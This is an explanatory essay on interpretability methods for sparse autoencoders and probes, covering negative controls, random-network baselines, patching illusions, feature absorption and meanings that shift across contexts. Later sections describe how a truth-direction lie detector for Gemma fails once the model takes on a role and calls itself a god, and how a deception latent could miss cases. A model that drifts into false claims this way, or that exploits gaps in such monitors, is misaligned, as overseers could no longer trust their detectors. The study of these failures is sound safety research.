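One safeguard is a negative control, in which the researcher runs the same analysis on something that can't contain the feature. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number.

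In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability needs the same check. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through an untrained copy of the early language model BERT, with random weights. Some directions in its activations still correlated significantly (at the 5% level) with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted the sentiment with some success.

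They expect the correlations to disappear once someone corrects for the number of tests. Other results can survive that correction. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a review containing "terrible" still produces different activations from one containing "wonderful", and a probe can learn the difference. Its accuracy may be well above chance, yet the network has learned nothing about sentiment. The researcher therefore has to compare the trained network with random networks instead of with chance. Running the analysis on B random networks gives a p-value:

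p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The comparison has to use the latents' scores rather than the number selected, because a rule that keeps the 100 best latents returns 100 from any network.

Randomising every weight tests whether the result depends on training at all, while randomising one block tests whether it depends on that block's trained weights. Neither control would necessarily catch the wrong label on the "wait" latent. A trained model may well detect "wait" better than a random network does, so the latent could beat the control even though its label is wrong. Catching this mistake requires a control that changes the text rather than the weights.

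### 248 latents for "reasoning"

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, built such controls for a label that several earlier studies had given to latents. Like those studies, they first selected candidates by contrast, comparing reasoning texts with ordinary web text. The reasoning texts were worked solutions to hard mathematics problems or, in separate runs, step-by-step answers to general questions. They took each latent's highest activation in every 64-token passage and computed Cohen's d, another contrast score, measured in standard deviations. They then kept the 100 latents with the highest d. In the main experiments, these lists had an average d of 0.68 to 1.04, so the latents did separate the two kinds of text.

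Next, the researchers found the tokens and short phrases on which each latent fired most strongly in the reasoning texts, and added a few of them to passages without reasoning. They tried several ways of adding them, such as putting three tokens at the start or scattering them through the passage, and used the strongest result. They counted a latent as at least weakly driven by tokens if its activation rose by a d of 0.2 or more and the rise was statistically significant. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the candidate latents met both criteria.

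The last step tested latents that had not responded to the cues. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, proposed a pattern that each latent might detect, then generated two kinds of possible counterexamples to the "reasoning" label. It wrote passages that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and it paraphrased the reasoning texts that activated the latent most, keeping their meaning. A passage without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it reached more than half of the latent's highest activation on the original reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted if it stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

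The table adds up the 14 combinations in the main results. Some latents may appear twice because the researchers tested each layer with two sets of reasoning texts.

| Step | Latents left |
|---|---|
| 100 highest contrasts in each combination | 1,400 |
| Little or no response to inserted cues | 364 |
| Tested with counterexamples, up to 20 per combination | 248 |
| Still qualified as reasoning latents | 0 |

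Many of the 248 latents responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The other 116 latents that passed the insertion test were not tested on the counterexamples, so a few of them might have passed that test too.

The insertion test alone is weaker evidence against the labels than the range of 45% to 90% suggests. The test counts small effects and uses the best of several attempts, and only 614 of the 1,400 candidates (44%) showed a large effect. Adding "wait" may also make a passage read slightly more like reconsideration, so a latent that did track reconsideration might also respond to the added word.

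The counterexamples are stronger evidence, because they include both the wording without the reasoning and the reasoning without the wording. But the standard is strict, since a latent has to respond to reasoning however it is phrased and to nothing that merely resembles it. The same language model also writes the counterexamples and makes the final judgment. It would help to know how often this search finds counterexamples to a label that researchers already have good reason to trust, such as one for French text.

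Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents chosen by contrast. Their experiments don't rule out that a model spreads its reasoning over many latents or represents it nonlinearly, or that a single latent responds to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning.

They also offer a reason to expect SAEs to favour cues. Suppose every reasoning text adds the same cue direction to the activation at strength 1. Each text also adds a part of about the same length, but this part varies from text to text and is spread over 1,000 other directions, giving each a strength of about 0.03. With perpendicular directions and an L1 penalty of λ = 0.2, the best code reduces every strength by λ/2 = 0.1 and sets any strength below 0.1 to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 0.9, while on average fewer than two of the 1,000 other directions keep a nonzero strength. This argument assumes that reasoning has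 no stable direction of its own. If it had one, the SAE could keep it as easily as the cue.

### Why steering does not rescue "wait"

Evidence that steering with the latent improves a model's reasoning could support the label. Ma and colleagues tested this with the top three latents at layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, adding each direction at twice the latent's highest activation on reasoning text. They measured reasoning on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

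| Latent | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

No latent improved either score. Ma and colleagues describe the results as minimal changes or degradations, but two of the drops on GPQA are large. GPQA questions have four options, so a score of 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing. The steering may have kept the model from giving usable answers, so the drops are weak evidence about what the latents normally do.

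An improvement would not have supported the label either. Steering with a latent for "wait" makes the model more likely to write "wait". In the text that models learn from, people who write "wait" often go back and check their work, so the model may do the same and give better answers. This could happen even if the latent represented only the word and other units did the checking. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple changes to the wording of a model's output substantially raised scores on such benchmarks. To support the label "reconsidering", a researcher would at least have to show that steering with the latent does something that inserting the word "wait" doesn't.

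### Good explanations for untrained networks

Researchers can't test millions of labels this carefully, so they often rely on automatic scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested those scores with a negative control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage activate the latent.

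In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the AUROC for these judgements was about the same whether the weights were trained or random. The AUROC does respond to some failures, though. It fell almost to chance when the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that "cat" never had the same vector twice.

This suggests how a random network can score so well. It gives "cat" the same vector every time, so an SAE can learn a latent for "cat", and the description "the word 'cat'" predicts its activity. Random weights need not destroy this kind of structure. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, x = Σ zᵢdᵢ, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

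Wx = Σ zᵢ(Wdᵢ)

which is a sum of equally few new directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

The label "the word 'cat'" is correct even in the random network, so a high average score isn't evidence that the latents reflect something the model learned. Heap and colleagues did separate trained from random networks with a second measurement, the entropy of each latent's activity over different tokens, which is higher when a latent spreads its activity over more of them. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract. In random networks it was usually lower, and latents did not become more complex with depth. But high entropy alone doesn't show that a label is right, because entropy was also high in the condition where every token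 had a new random vector.

### SAEs with frozen parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. One baseline freezes the decoder's directions at random values, and another freezes the encoder's. A third, the soft-frozen decoder, lets each direction move during training but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more.

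The table compares SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with about 160 active latents per token. The probing columns give the accuracy of a classifier that uses the single best latent or the best five for a concept. The editing score comes from swapping latents between two subjects, such as Paris and Tokyo. It averages how often the swap changes the intended fact, such as the country, and how often it leaves other facts unchanged.

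| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Automatic descriptions predicted whether a latent would fire with 0.90 accuracy for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one, which is almost equal.

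The researchers conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every test. The frozen decoder comes close in probing with one latent but does badly in editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Guessing gives 0.5 in probing, and an edit that changed nothing would also score about 0.5 because it would leave all the other facts alone. The frozen decoder's 0.554 in editing is therefore only slightly better than changing nothing.

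They also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. All four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The recovered features were mainly the most frequent ones, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that a rare feature has its own latent.

### What trained dictionaries still do better

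Defenders of SAEs can object that these baselines are only partly random. Descriptions and probes both depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder still learns its encoder, so its good scores on these tests may come from what the encoder learned. An SAE with a frozen encoder is a fairer baseline here, and it does worse. Only about 30% of its latents had descriptions with an accuracy above 0.7.

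Training can also align a soft-frozen latent with a feature far more than chance would allow, though the latent is very unlikely to match the feature closely. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with a given feature.

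A good reply to this objection is that an SAE can do well on at least one standard measure, the variance it explains, before its directions have moved far. The researchers chose 0.8 because an ordinary SAE's directions were still about that close to their random starts after 10% of training. By then the SAE already explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end.

Training does improve the scores. On two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, with three random seeds, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than frozen ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. In probing with five latents, the best baseline trailed by 3.0% to 7.9%. In the table, that difference means about 20 errors per hundred for the baseline and 15 for the trained SAEs.

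Other negative controls have shown a clearer advantage for trained networks. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which description scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and small random networks scored relatively low in their own tests. They also cite a chess study in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. In the 96-SAE study of GPT-2, most latents recurred across seeds only when the network was trained.

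Heap and colleagues object to relying on aggregate scores, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* presents its findings as "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Neither team claims that SAEs learn nothing. The evidence supports treating a dictionary's margin over a suitable baseline as more informative than the score itself. But even a large margin would describe the dictionary as a whole, so any particular label in it could still be wrong.

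### When part of an activation does more than the whole

Causal tests also need a control. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how patching along a chosen direction can mislead, as in the earlier example with two coordinates. In that example, the misleading direction combines a disconnected part, which has no effect on the output, with a dormant part, which has the same value on both prompts. Patching along either part alone would therefore leave the output unchanged.

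MLPs can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so changes along at least 2,304 independent directions don't affect later layers. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to learn a direction that changes the answer when patched, and it can easily combine a disconnected direction with a dormant one. Makelov and colleagues found that DAS did this in the IOI task. It learned a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although that layer had a negligible role in the circuit researchers had found by hand.

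They do not reject the method altogether. In the same task, they found a direction in the residual stream that encodes the position, and they confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. They think the residual stream is less prone to the illusion than MLP layers.

Their interpretation is contested. The MLP layer can also be described mathematically as containing two directions that both carry the feature and whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues think models are unlikely to work this way, because such pairs would have to exist in nearly every MLP layer that lies between two components passing on a feature. Wu and colleagues disputed the dormant-pathway interpretation in a 2024 reply, according to Tanyel and Ayvaz's *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026).

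Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a control that doesn't depend on settling this dispute. They compare patching along the learned direction with patching the entire activation, which involves no learning. In the two-coordinate example, replacing the whole Colosseum activation (−1, 0) with the Louvre's (1, 0) has no effect on the answer, because only the unused coordinate changes. Patching along one diagonal gives (0, 1), which pushes towards "Paris", while patching along the other gives (0, −1), which pushes equally far away from it. These two effects add up to the whole patch's effect of zero.

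Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts always add up in this way. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the activation moves the answer in the opposite direction. In the IOI case, the learned direction moved the logit difference by 46.7% in the intended direction, while patching the entire MLP layer moved it by 8% the other way. However this is interpreted, the layer as a whole did not produce the effect attributed to the direction.

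The problem also occurs outside MLPs. In a small Qwen model processing film reviews, a direction that DAS learned at the model's final activation moved the answer three times as far as replacing that whole activation did. The usual training objective rewards larger effects without limit. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. So a direction with a larger effect than other directions is not necessarily a better candidate for the label.

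### Controls for a claim about a label

A label can make several claims at once, and each needs its own control.

| Claim | What else could explain the result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The latent fires on the concept | It fires on a cue that often accompanies the concept | Texts with the cue but not the concept, and with the concept but not the cue |
| The model learned the feature in training | The text or the architecture provides it | The same analysis on networks with random weights |
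| The SAE learned to isolate it | Any large dictionary contains a latent that scores as well | SAEs with a frozen encoder or decoder |
| The direction carries the concept in ordinary use | The patch activates a dormant pathway | A patch of the whole activation at the same place |
| Steering changes the named process | Steering only adds a word that triggers the process | Inserting the word without steering |

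The researcher should write down the label before collecting the first kind of text. Otherwise, they can easily stretch it to cover each new exception. Positive controls matter too, because a search that finds counterexamples to every label would be no more informative than one that finds none. In tests that remove latents, the controls should also match the chosen latent's firing rate.

When a label fails, a narrower one may still fit the latent. For example, "openings such as 'Let's break down'" may predict the latent's activity much better than "reasoning" does. An auditor who uses the narrower label also knows that a model can reason without activating the latent.

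## Does a feature keep its meaning in other contexts?

Researchers test a feature's label on a limited number of texts, then rely on it for others. On a new kind of text, the feature may respond to something unrelated to its label, or it may represent whatever that text is about. It may also fail to activate on some examples of the labeled concept. Its meaning can change partway through a conversation or after further training.

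### One neuron in several corpora

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the meaning of neurons in BERT's final layer by reading the ten sentences that activated each one most. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences were historical statements that began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have seen a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt that it was the neuron's meaning.

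Other neurons behaved the same way, averaging 2.5 distinct patterns each across four corpora. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were random or were the ones that most strongly activated a neuron or a random direction. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, so a pattern in a direction's most activating sentences is weak evidence that the direction represents anything in the model.

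This happens partly because each corpus occupies its own region of activation space, within which similar sentences lie close together. Suppose the second coordinate is near 0 for Quora questions and near 5 for Wikipedia passages. The sentences with the largest first coordinate then form two distant clusters, one per corpus. Each cluster is coherent, but the two need not resemble each other.

Some directions may still have a meaning that holds everywhere. To look for them, the researchers tracked how often particular words appeared in sentences further along a neuron's direction. In any one corpus, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily for 23–30% of neuron–word pairs. Only 7.4% of pairs showed a steady change in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, little more than the 6% expected if the two corpora were unrelated. But in about four fifths of those pairs, the frequency rose in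 both corpora or fell in both, compared with half expected by chance, so the corpora seem to share some directions.

### Words with several senses

SAEs are supposed to give unrelated meanings separate latents. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half, as with astronauts in "space" and the "space" between someone's teeth. The test is whether the same latent fires most strongly on the word in both sentences.

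In GPT-2 small, SAEs on deeper layers were better at using different latents for different senses of a word. SAEs on attention outputs were also better at this than SAEs on MLPs or the residual stream. We would expect this if the model works out the sense gradually, by bringing in information from the surrounding words.

The researchers also compared SAE designs by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here, recall is the share of same-sense pairs that get the same latent, and precision is the share of same-latent pairs that have the same sense. Plain ReLU SAEs scored highest and TopK SAEs lowest, although TopK was designed to reconstruct activations better at a given sparsity.

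That ranking is hard to interpret, because an SAE can get a fair F1 score without separating any senses. If the strongest latent on "space" always represents only the word itself, whatever its sense, recall is 1, precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The test also ignores every latent but the strongest, so it would miss a weaker one that carries the sense. By default, the SAEs were trained on text from the same dataset as the test, so the results don't show how well they separate senses in other text.

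### Latents that follow the topic

A latent can also have a clear meaning within each text that changes from one text to another. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found possible examples among Gemma 2 2B's dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so that together they represent both directions along a single line.

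These latents don't seem to be an accident of training. When the researchers removed the subspace that the dense latents span and trained a new SAE on what was left, it learned hardly any dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by the same number of ordinary latents did not have this effect.

In the middle layers, some pairs of latents fire on long stretches of text about one topic, and the active latent often switches when the topic changes. In one text, latent 7541 seemed to track facts about a casino, while its partner, latent 2009, seemed to track the search for a buyer. In another, the same two latents seemed to track healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues call such latents context-binding.

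A steering experiment tested whether the model uses these directions. The model continued a text three times: once without steering and once steered towards each latent of the pair. A language model then judged which latent's examples each continuation resembled, or answered "unclear". For several pairs, steering reliably moved the continuation towards the topic that the latent had tracked in that text.

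For the 11 pairs that responded best to steering, the judge answered "unclear" in 2–5% of cases when the test used examples from the same text, and in 53–80% when it used examples from other texts. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge should not show such a gap, because its examples are about the bridge in every text.

But the gap doesn't prove that the meaning changes. Sun and colleagues say it is difficult to rule out that these directions encode "general uninterpretable" features. For example, latent 7541 might always mark background information and latent 2009 a current event. Those meanings would fit both the casino and healthcare stories, but a judge who compared a casino text with healthcare examples could easily miss them. A fairer test would give the judge such an abstract label and see whether the judge can use it to predict the effect of steering in new texts.

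Many pipelines would miss these latents. The civility study, for instance, dropped any latent that fired on more than 1% of the training data.

### A latent for S that misses "short"

A latent with a stable meaning can still fail to fire on some inputs that fit that meaning. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied latents that respond to a word's first letter. In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 fires on words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe detects the S.

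Another latent, 1085, fires on "short" and its variants. Its direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the activation. Ablating latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for S over other letters. After the researchers removed the S component from its direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect, which shows that the latent had absorbed the feature "starts with S".

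This gap lowers the sparsity penalty for the same reason that a "blue square" latent does. Suppose one feature is present in 25% of inputs and a narrower one in 5%, always together with the first. Both have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. With a latent for each, the average L1 penalty is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. If the narrower latent instead covers both features when they occur together, its strength is √2, and the general latent fires only on the other 20% of inputs. The penalty falls to 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27, and the reconstruction is still perfect. In a simulation with these frequencies, the SAE learned a general latent that didn't fire when the narrower feature was present. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered both.

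Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the sparsity didn't solve the problem. In SAEs with few active latents, first-letter latents tended to be right when they fired but missed many words, while in those with many active latents, they tended to miss fewer words but fire on more of the wrong ones.

Absorption makes a latent's recall depend on the corpus. A latent for words starting with S that fails to activate on "short" would miss few of those words in a newspaper but more in clothing reviews. An auditor faces the same risk with a latent for deception, which could fail to activate on the kinds of deception that have their own latents.

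### Penalising absorption across a batch

The L1 penalty treats each token separately, so it can't favour a latent that fires consistently across tokens. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, add a penalty computed over a whole batch:

(1/n) Σᵢ ρᵢ² (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

Here n is the number of latents, Zᵢ is the list of latent i's strengths across the batch, and j is the latent whose direction is closest to latent i's. The weight ρᵢ is the cosine between the two directions, or zero if the cosine is negative.

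Suppose a batch has five words that start with S, one of which is "short". With separate latents, the strengths are (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), and the Euclidean lengths of these vectors add up to √5 + 1 ≈ 3.24. With absorption, the strengths are (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0, √2), and the lengths add up to 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41. The batch penalty is therefore lower with separate latents, whereas the L1 penalty is lower with absorption (5.41 versus 6).

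The lengths alone would not remove absorption completely. If the S latent loses only a third of its strength on "short", the sum is 3.16, lower than at either extreme. The weight ρ² then has to remove the remaining absorption, since it reaches zero only when the two directions are perpendicular. Jin and colleagues say that their guarantee is conditional, and report that its condition held for 88.1% of the absorption pairs they checked.

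The table gives absorption rates on the first-letter task, and lower rates are better. Batch TopK is the ordinary SAE to which the researchers added their penalty. OrtSAE directly penalises similar directions, and Matryoshka SAEs train nested subsets of the latents so that each subset can reconstruct the activation on its own. The last column compares the model's predictions with and without the SAE, and a score of 1 is perfect.

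| SAE | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Prediction score, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.0074 | 0.9621 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.0034 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.041 | 0.0018 | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.0032 | 0.9597 |

C²R removes about two thirds of the absorption in Gemma and nearly three quarters in Llama. Matryoshka SAEs have even less absorption on both models, although Jin and colleagues state in places that C²R has the least of all the methods. They prefer C²R because Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct less well, but the difference is only 0.003 on Gemma and 0.0005 on Llama. On Gemma, the 95% intervals for C²R and OrtSAE overlap, so most of the benefit there may come from keeping directions apart, which both methods do.

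A penalty on similar directions could also wrongly merge or separate latents. Jin and colleagues warn that C²R may suppress legitimate latents whose directions are moderately similar. Even the best SAE in the table still has gaps, so a researcher who needs high recall should search for them. One way is to run a probe for the concept and read the texts where the probe fires but the latent doesn't.

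### "Factuality" that reverses during a conversation

Researchers have proposed reading a direction for truth as a lie detector. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether such a direction keeps its meaning in Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes-or-no questions, supplied each possible answer, and trained a logistic regression on the activations at the answer to recognise the factual one. If φ is the regression's score, the margin is

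Σ [φ(factual answer) − φ(false answer)]

summed over the questions. A positive margin means that the direction still separates the answers correctly, and a negative one means that it has them the wrong way round.

Telling the model that it was "opposite day", with a few examples, reversed the margin. The direction might have tracked only which answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore retrained the direction with opposite-day prompts included, so that it had to pick out the factual answer under both instructions.

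They then replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it praises the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. A conversation that Gemma had actually produced gave similar results. The share of questions the model answered correctly also changed.

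| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The direction may have changed its meaning, or it may always have meant "true according to the current speaker", which matches factual truth until the model takes on a strange role. The second reading would explain why general questions were unaffected, since a believer in chakras still thinks that sound can't cross a vacuum. Other results also fit this reading. When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the role. Science-fiction stories, which don't give the model a role, had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues favour role play over a change in the model's beliefs as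 the explanation.

A lie detector would fail under either interpretation, and retesting it on general questions during the conversation would not reveal the failure. Steering was also unreliable, and in some cases the same intervention had opposite effects on the model's answers at different points in a conversation.

The evidence covers only a few conversations. The steering experiments don't show that the model uses the factuality direction, because they changed activations before the answer, while the margins come from the answer itself. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, which suggests that tests on small models could miss the problem.

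Further training raises the same difficulty. If training turned a concept's direction by 60 degrees, the old direction would pick up only half the concept's strength (cos 60° = 0.5), and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model used the concept less. OpenAI's audit depended on comparing latents before and after training on bad advice. Steering tests on both the original and retrained models make that comparison more credible for the toxic persona latent, but an auditor would need to run such tests for every latent compared.

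### Mapping a latent's effects

If a description of what activates a latent doesn't carry over to new contexts, a description of what it does might. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, introduced Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA) to find out. It removes one latent in up to 64 contexts where it is active and records the change in the logits of all possible next tokens:

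Δ = logits without the latent − logits with it

Both runs use the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, so reconstruction error doesn't count as an effect of the latent. FEGA then examines the shape of the cloud of Δ vectors. If the average cosine between pairs of vectors is high, the latent has one consistent effect, which Hoang and colleagues call a ray. Otherwise, FEGA checks whether the effects point in both directions along one line, form several clusters or span a few dimensions. Clouds with no such structure count as diffuse or undefined.

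The researchers applied FEGA to three SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They distinguished value-like latents, which relate to stored facts such as the country a city is in, from pointer-like ones, which support operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. To find pointer-like latents, they kept those active on at least 90% of the prompts in one of four tasks. Removing nine of the selected latents together from one SAE lowered accuracy on a lookup task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other, similarly active latents left it at 93.6% on average.

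Even so, their effects were inconsistent. Of 239 selections, which include some latents selected in more than one task, 159 had undefined geometry, 74 were diffuse, three were rays, and three filled a low-dimensional space.

The value-like latents had more structure. Depending on the SAE, 14–36% of those active in enough contexts had effects that spanned few dimensions. But the comparison with pointer-like latents may be uneven. FEGA counts effects as structured only if they span at most eight dimensions. It accepts latents with as few as eight contexts, and eight effects can't span more than eight dimensions. Pointer-like latents fire on nearly every prompt, so they probably had all 64 contexts. Rays were rare in both groups, with 25 among 10,632 value-like latents.

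A latent can have a consistent function even if its effects form a diffuse cloud. Suppose that removing a copying latent lowers only the logit of "apple" in one prompt and only the logit of "car" in another, by the same amount. The two effects have a cosine similarity of zero, yet in both prompts the latent raises the logit of the word to be copied. If the researcher instead recorded the change in the logit of the correct word, the two effects would be identical.

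### What a reliable description costs

The most modest remedy is to state the domain in the label, such as "questions about songs, in Quora questions". Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets, and each dataset where the label holds extends its domain. A monitor can sometimes detect text from outside the domain, since a simple classifier could use BERT's activations to tell the four corpora apart. But every new domain requires another round of tests, and an auditor can't rely on the label for unfamiliar text, where it is most needed. A domain defined by the kind of text would also miss a feature whose meaning reverses within a single conversation.

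Describing units by their effects suits people who want to steer a model, because it measures what they care about. The "sadness" latent that produced boredom would have failed such a test. But the method requires a lot of computation. Removing each of 65,536 latents in 64 contexts takes about 4.2 million runs, so a researcher would have to screen the latents first. Much of that work would produce no usable description, as with the 159 undefined cases. FEGA also measures only the effect on the next token, and a latent's effect on a whole passage could be quite different.

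The third option is to select a latent together with a context, for example "latent 7541, in this article, tracks facts about the casino". The steering results for context-binding latents support such descriptions, but adding contexts multiplies the number of hypotheses. With 16,384 latents and ten contexts, a researcher has 163,840 pairs to test, and if the contexts divide a fixed set of texts equally, each test has a tenth of the data. The researcher also can't use a pair chosen in one article to predict what the latent will track in the next.

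A rule that covers many contexts would be more useful, such as "supports whichever word the prompt says to copy". The researcher can choose the rule on some prompts and test it on others, as with an ordinary label, but must know in advance which property of the context matters, such as the correct word, the topic or the speaker's role. In a copying task, the researcher already knows that the correct word matters. Nobody has yet found a rule that predicts what latents 7541 and 2009 will track in a new text.
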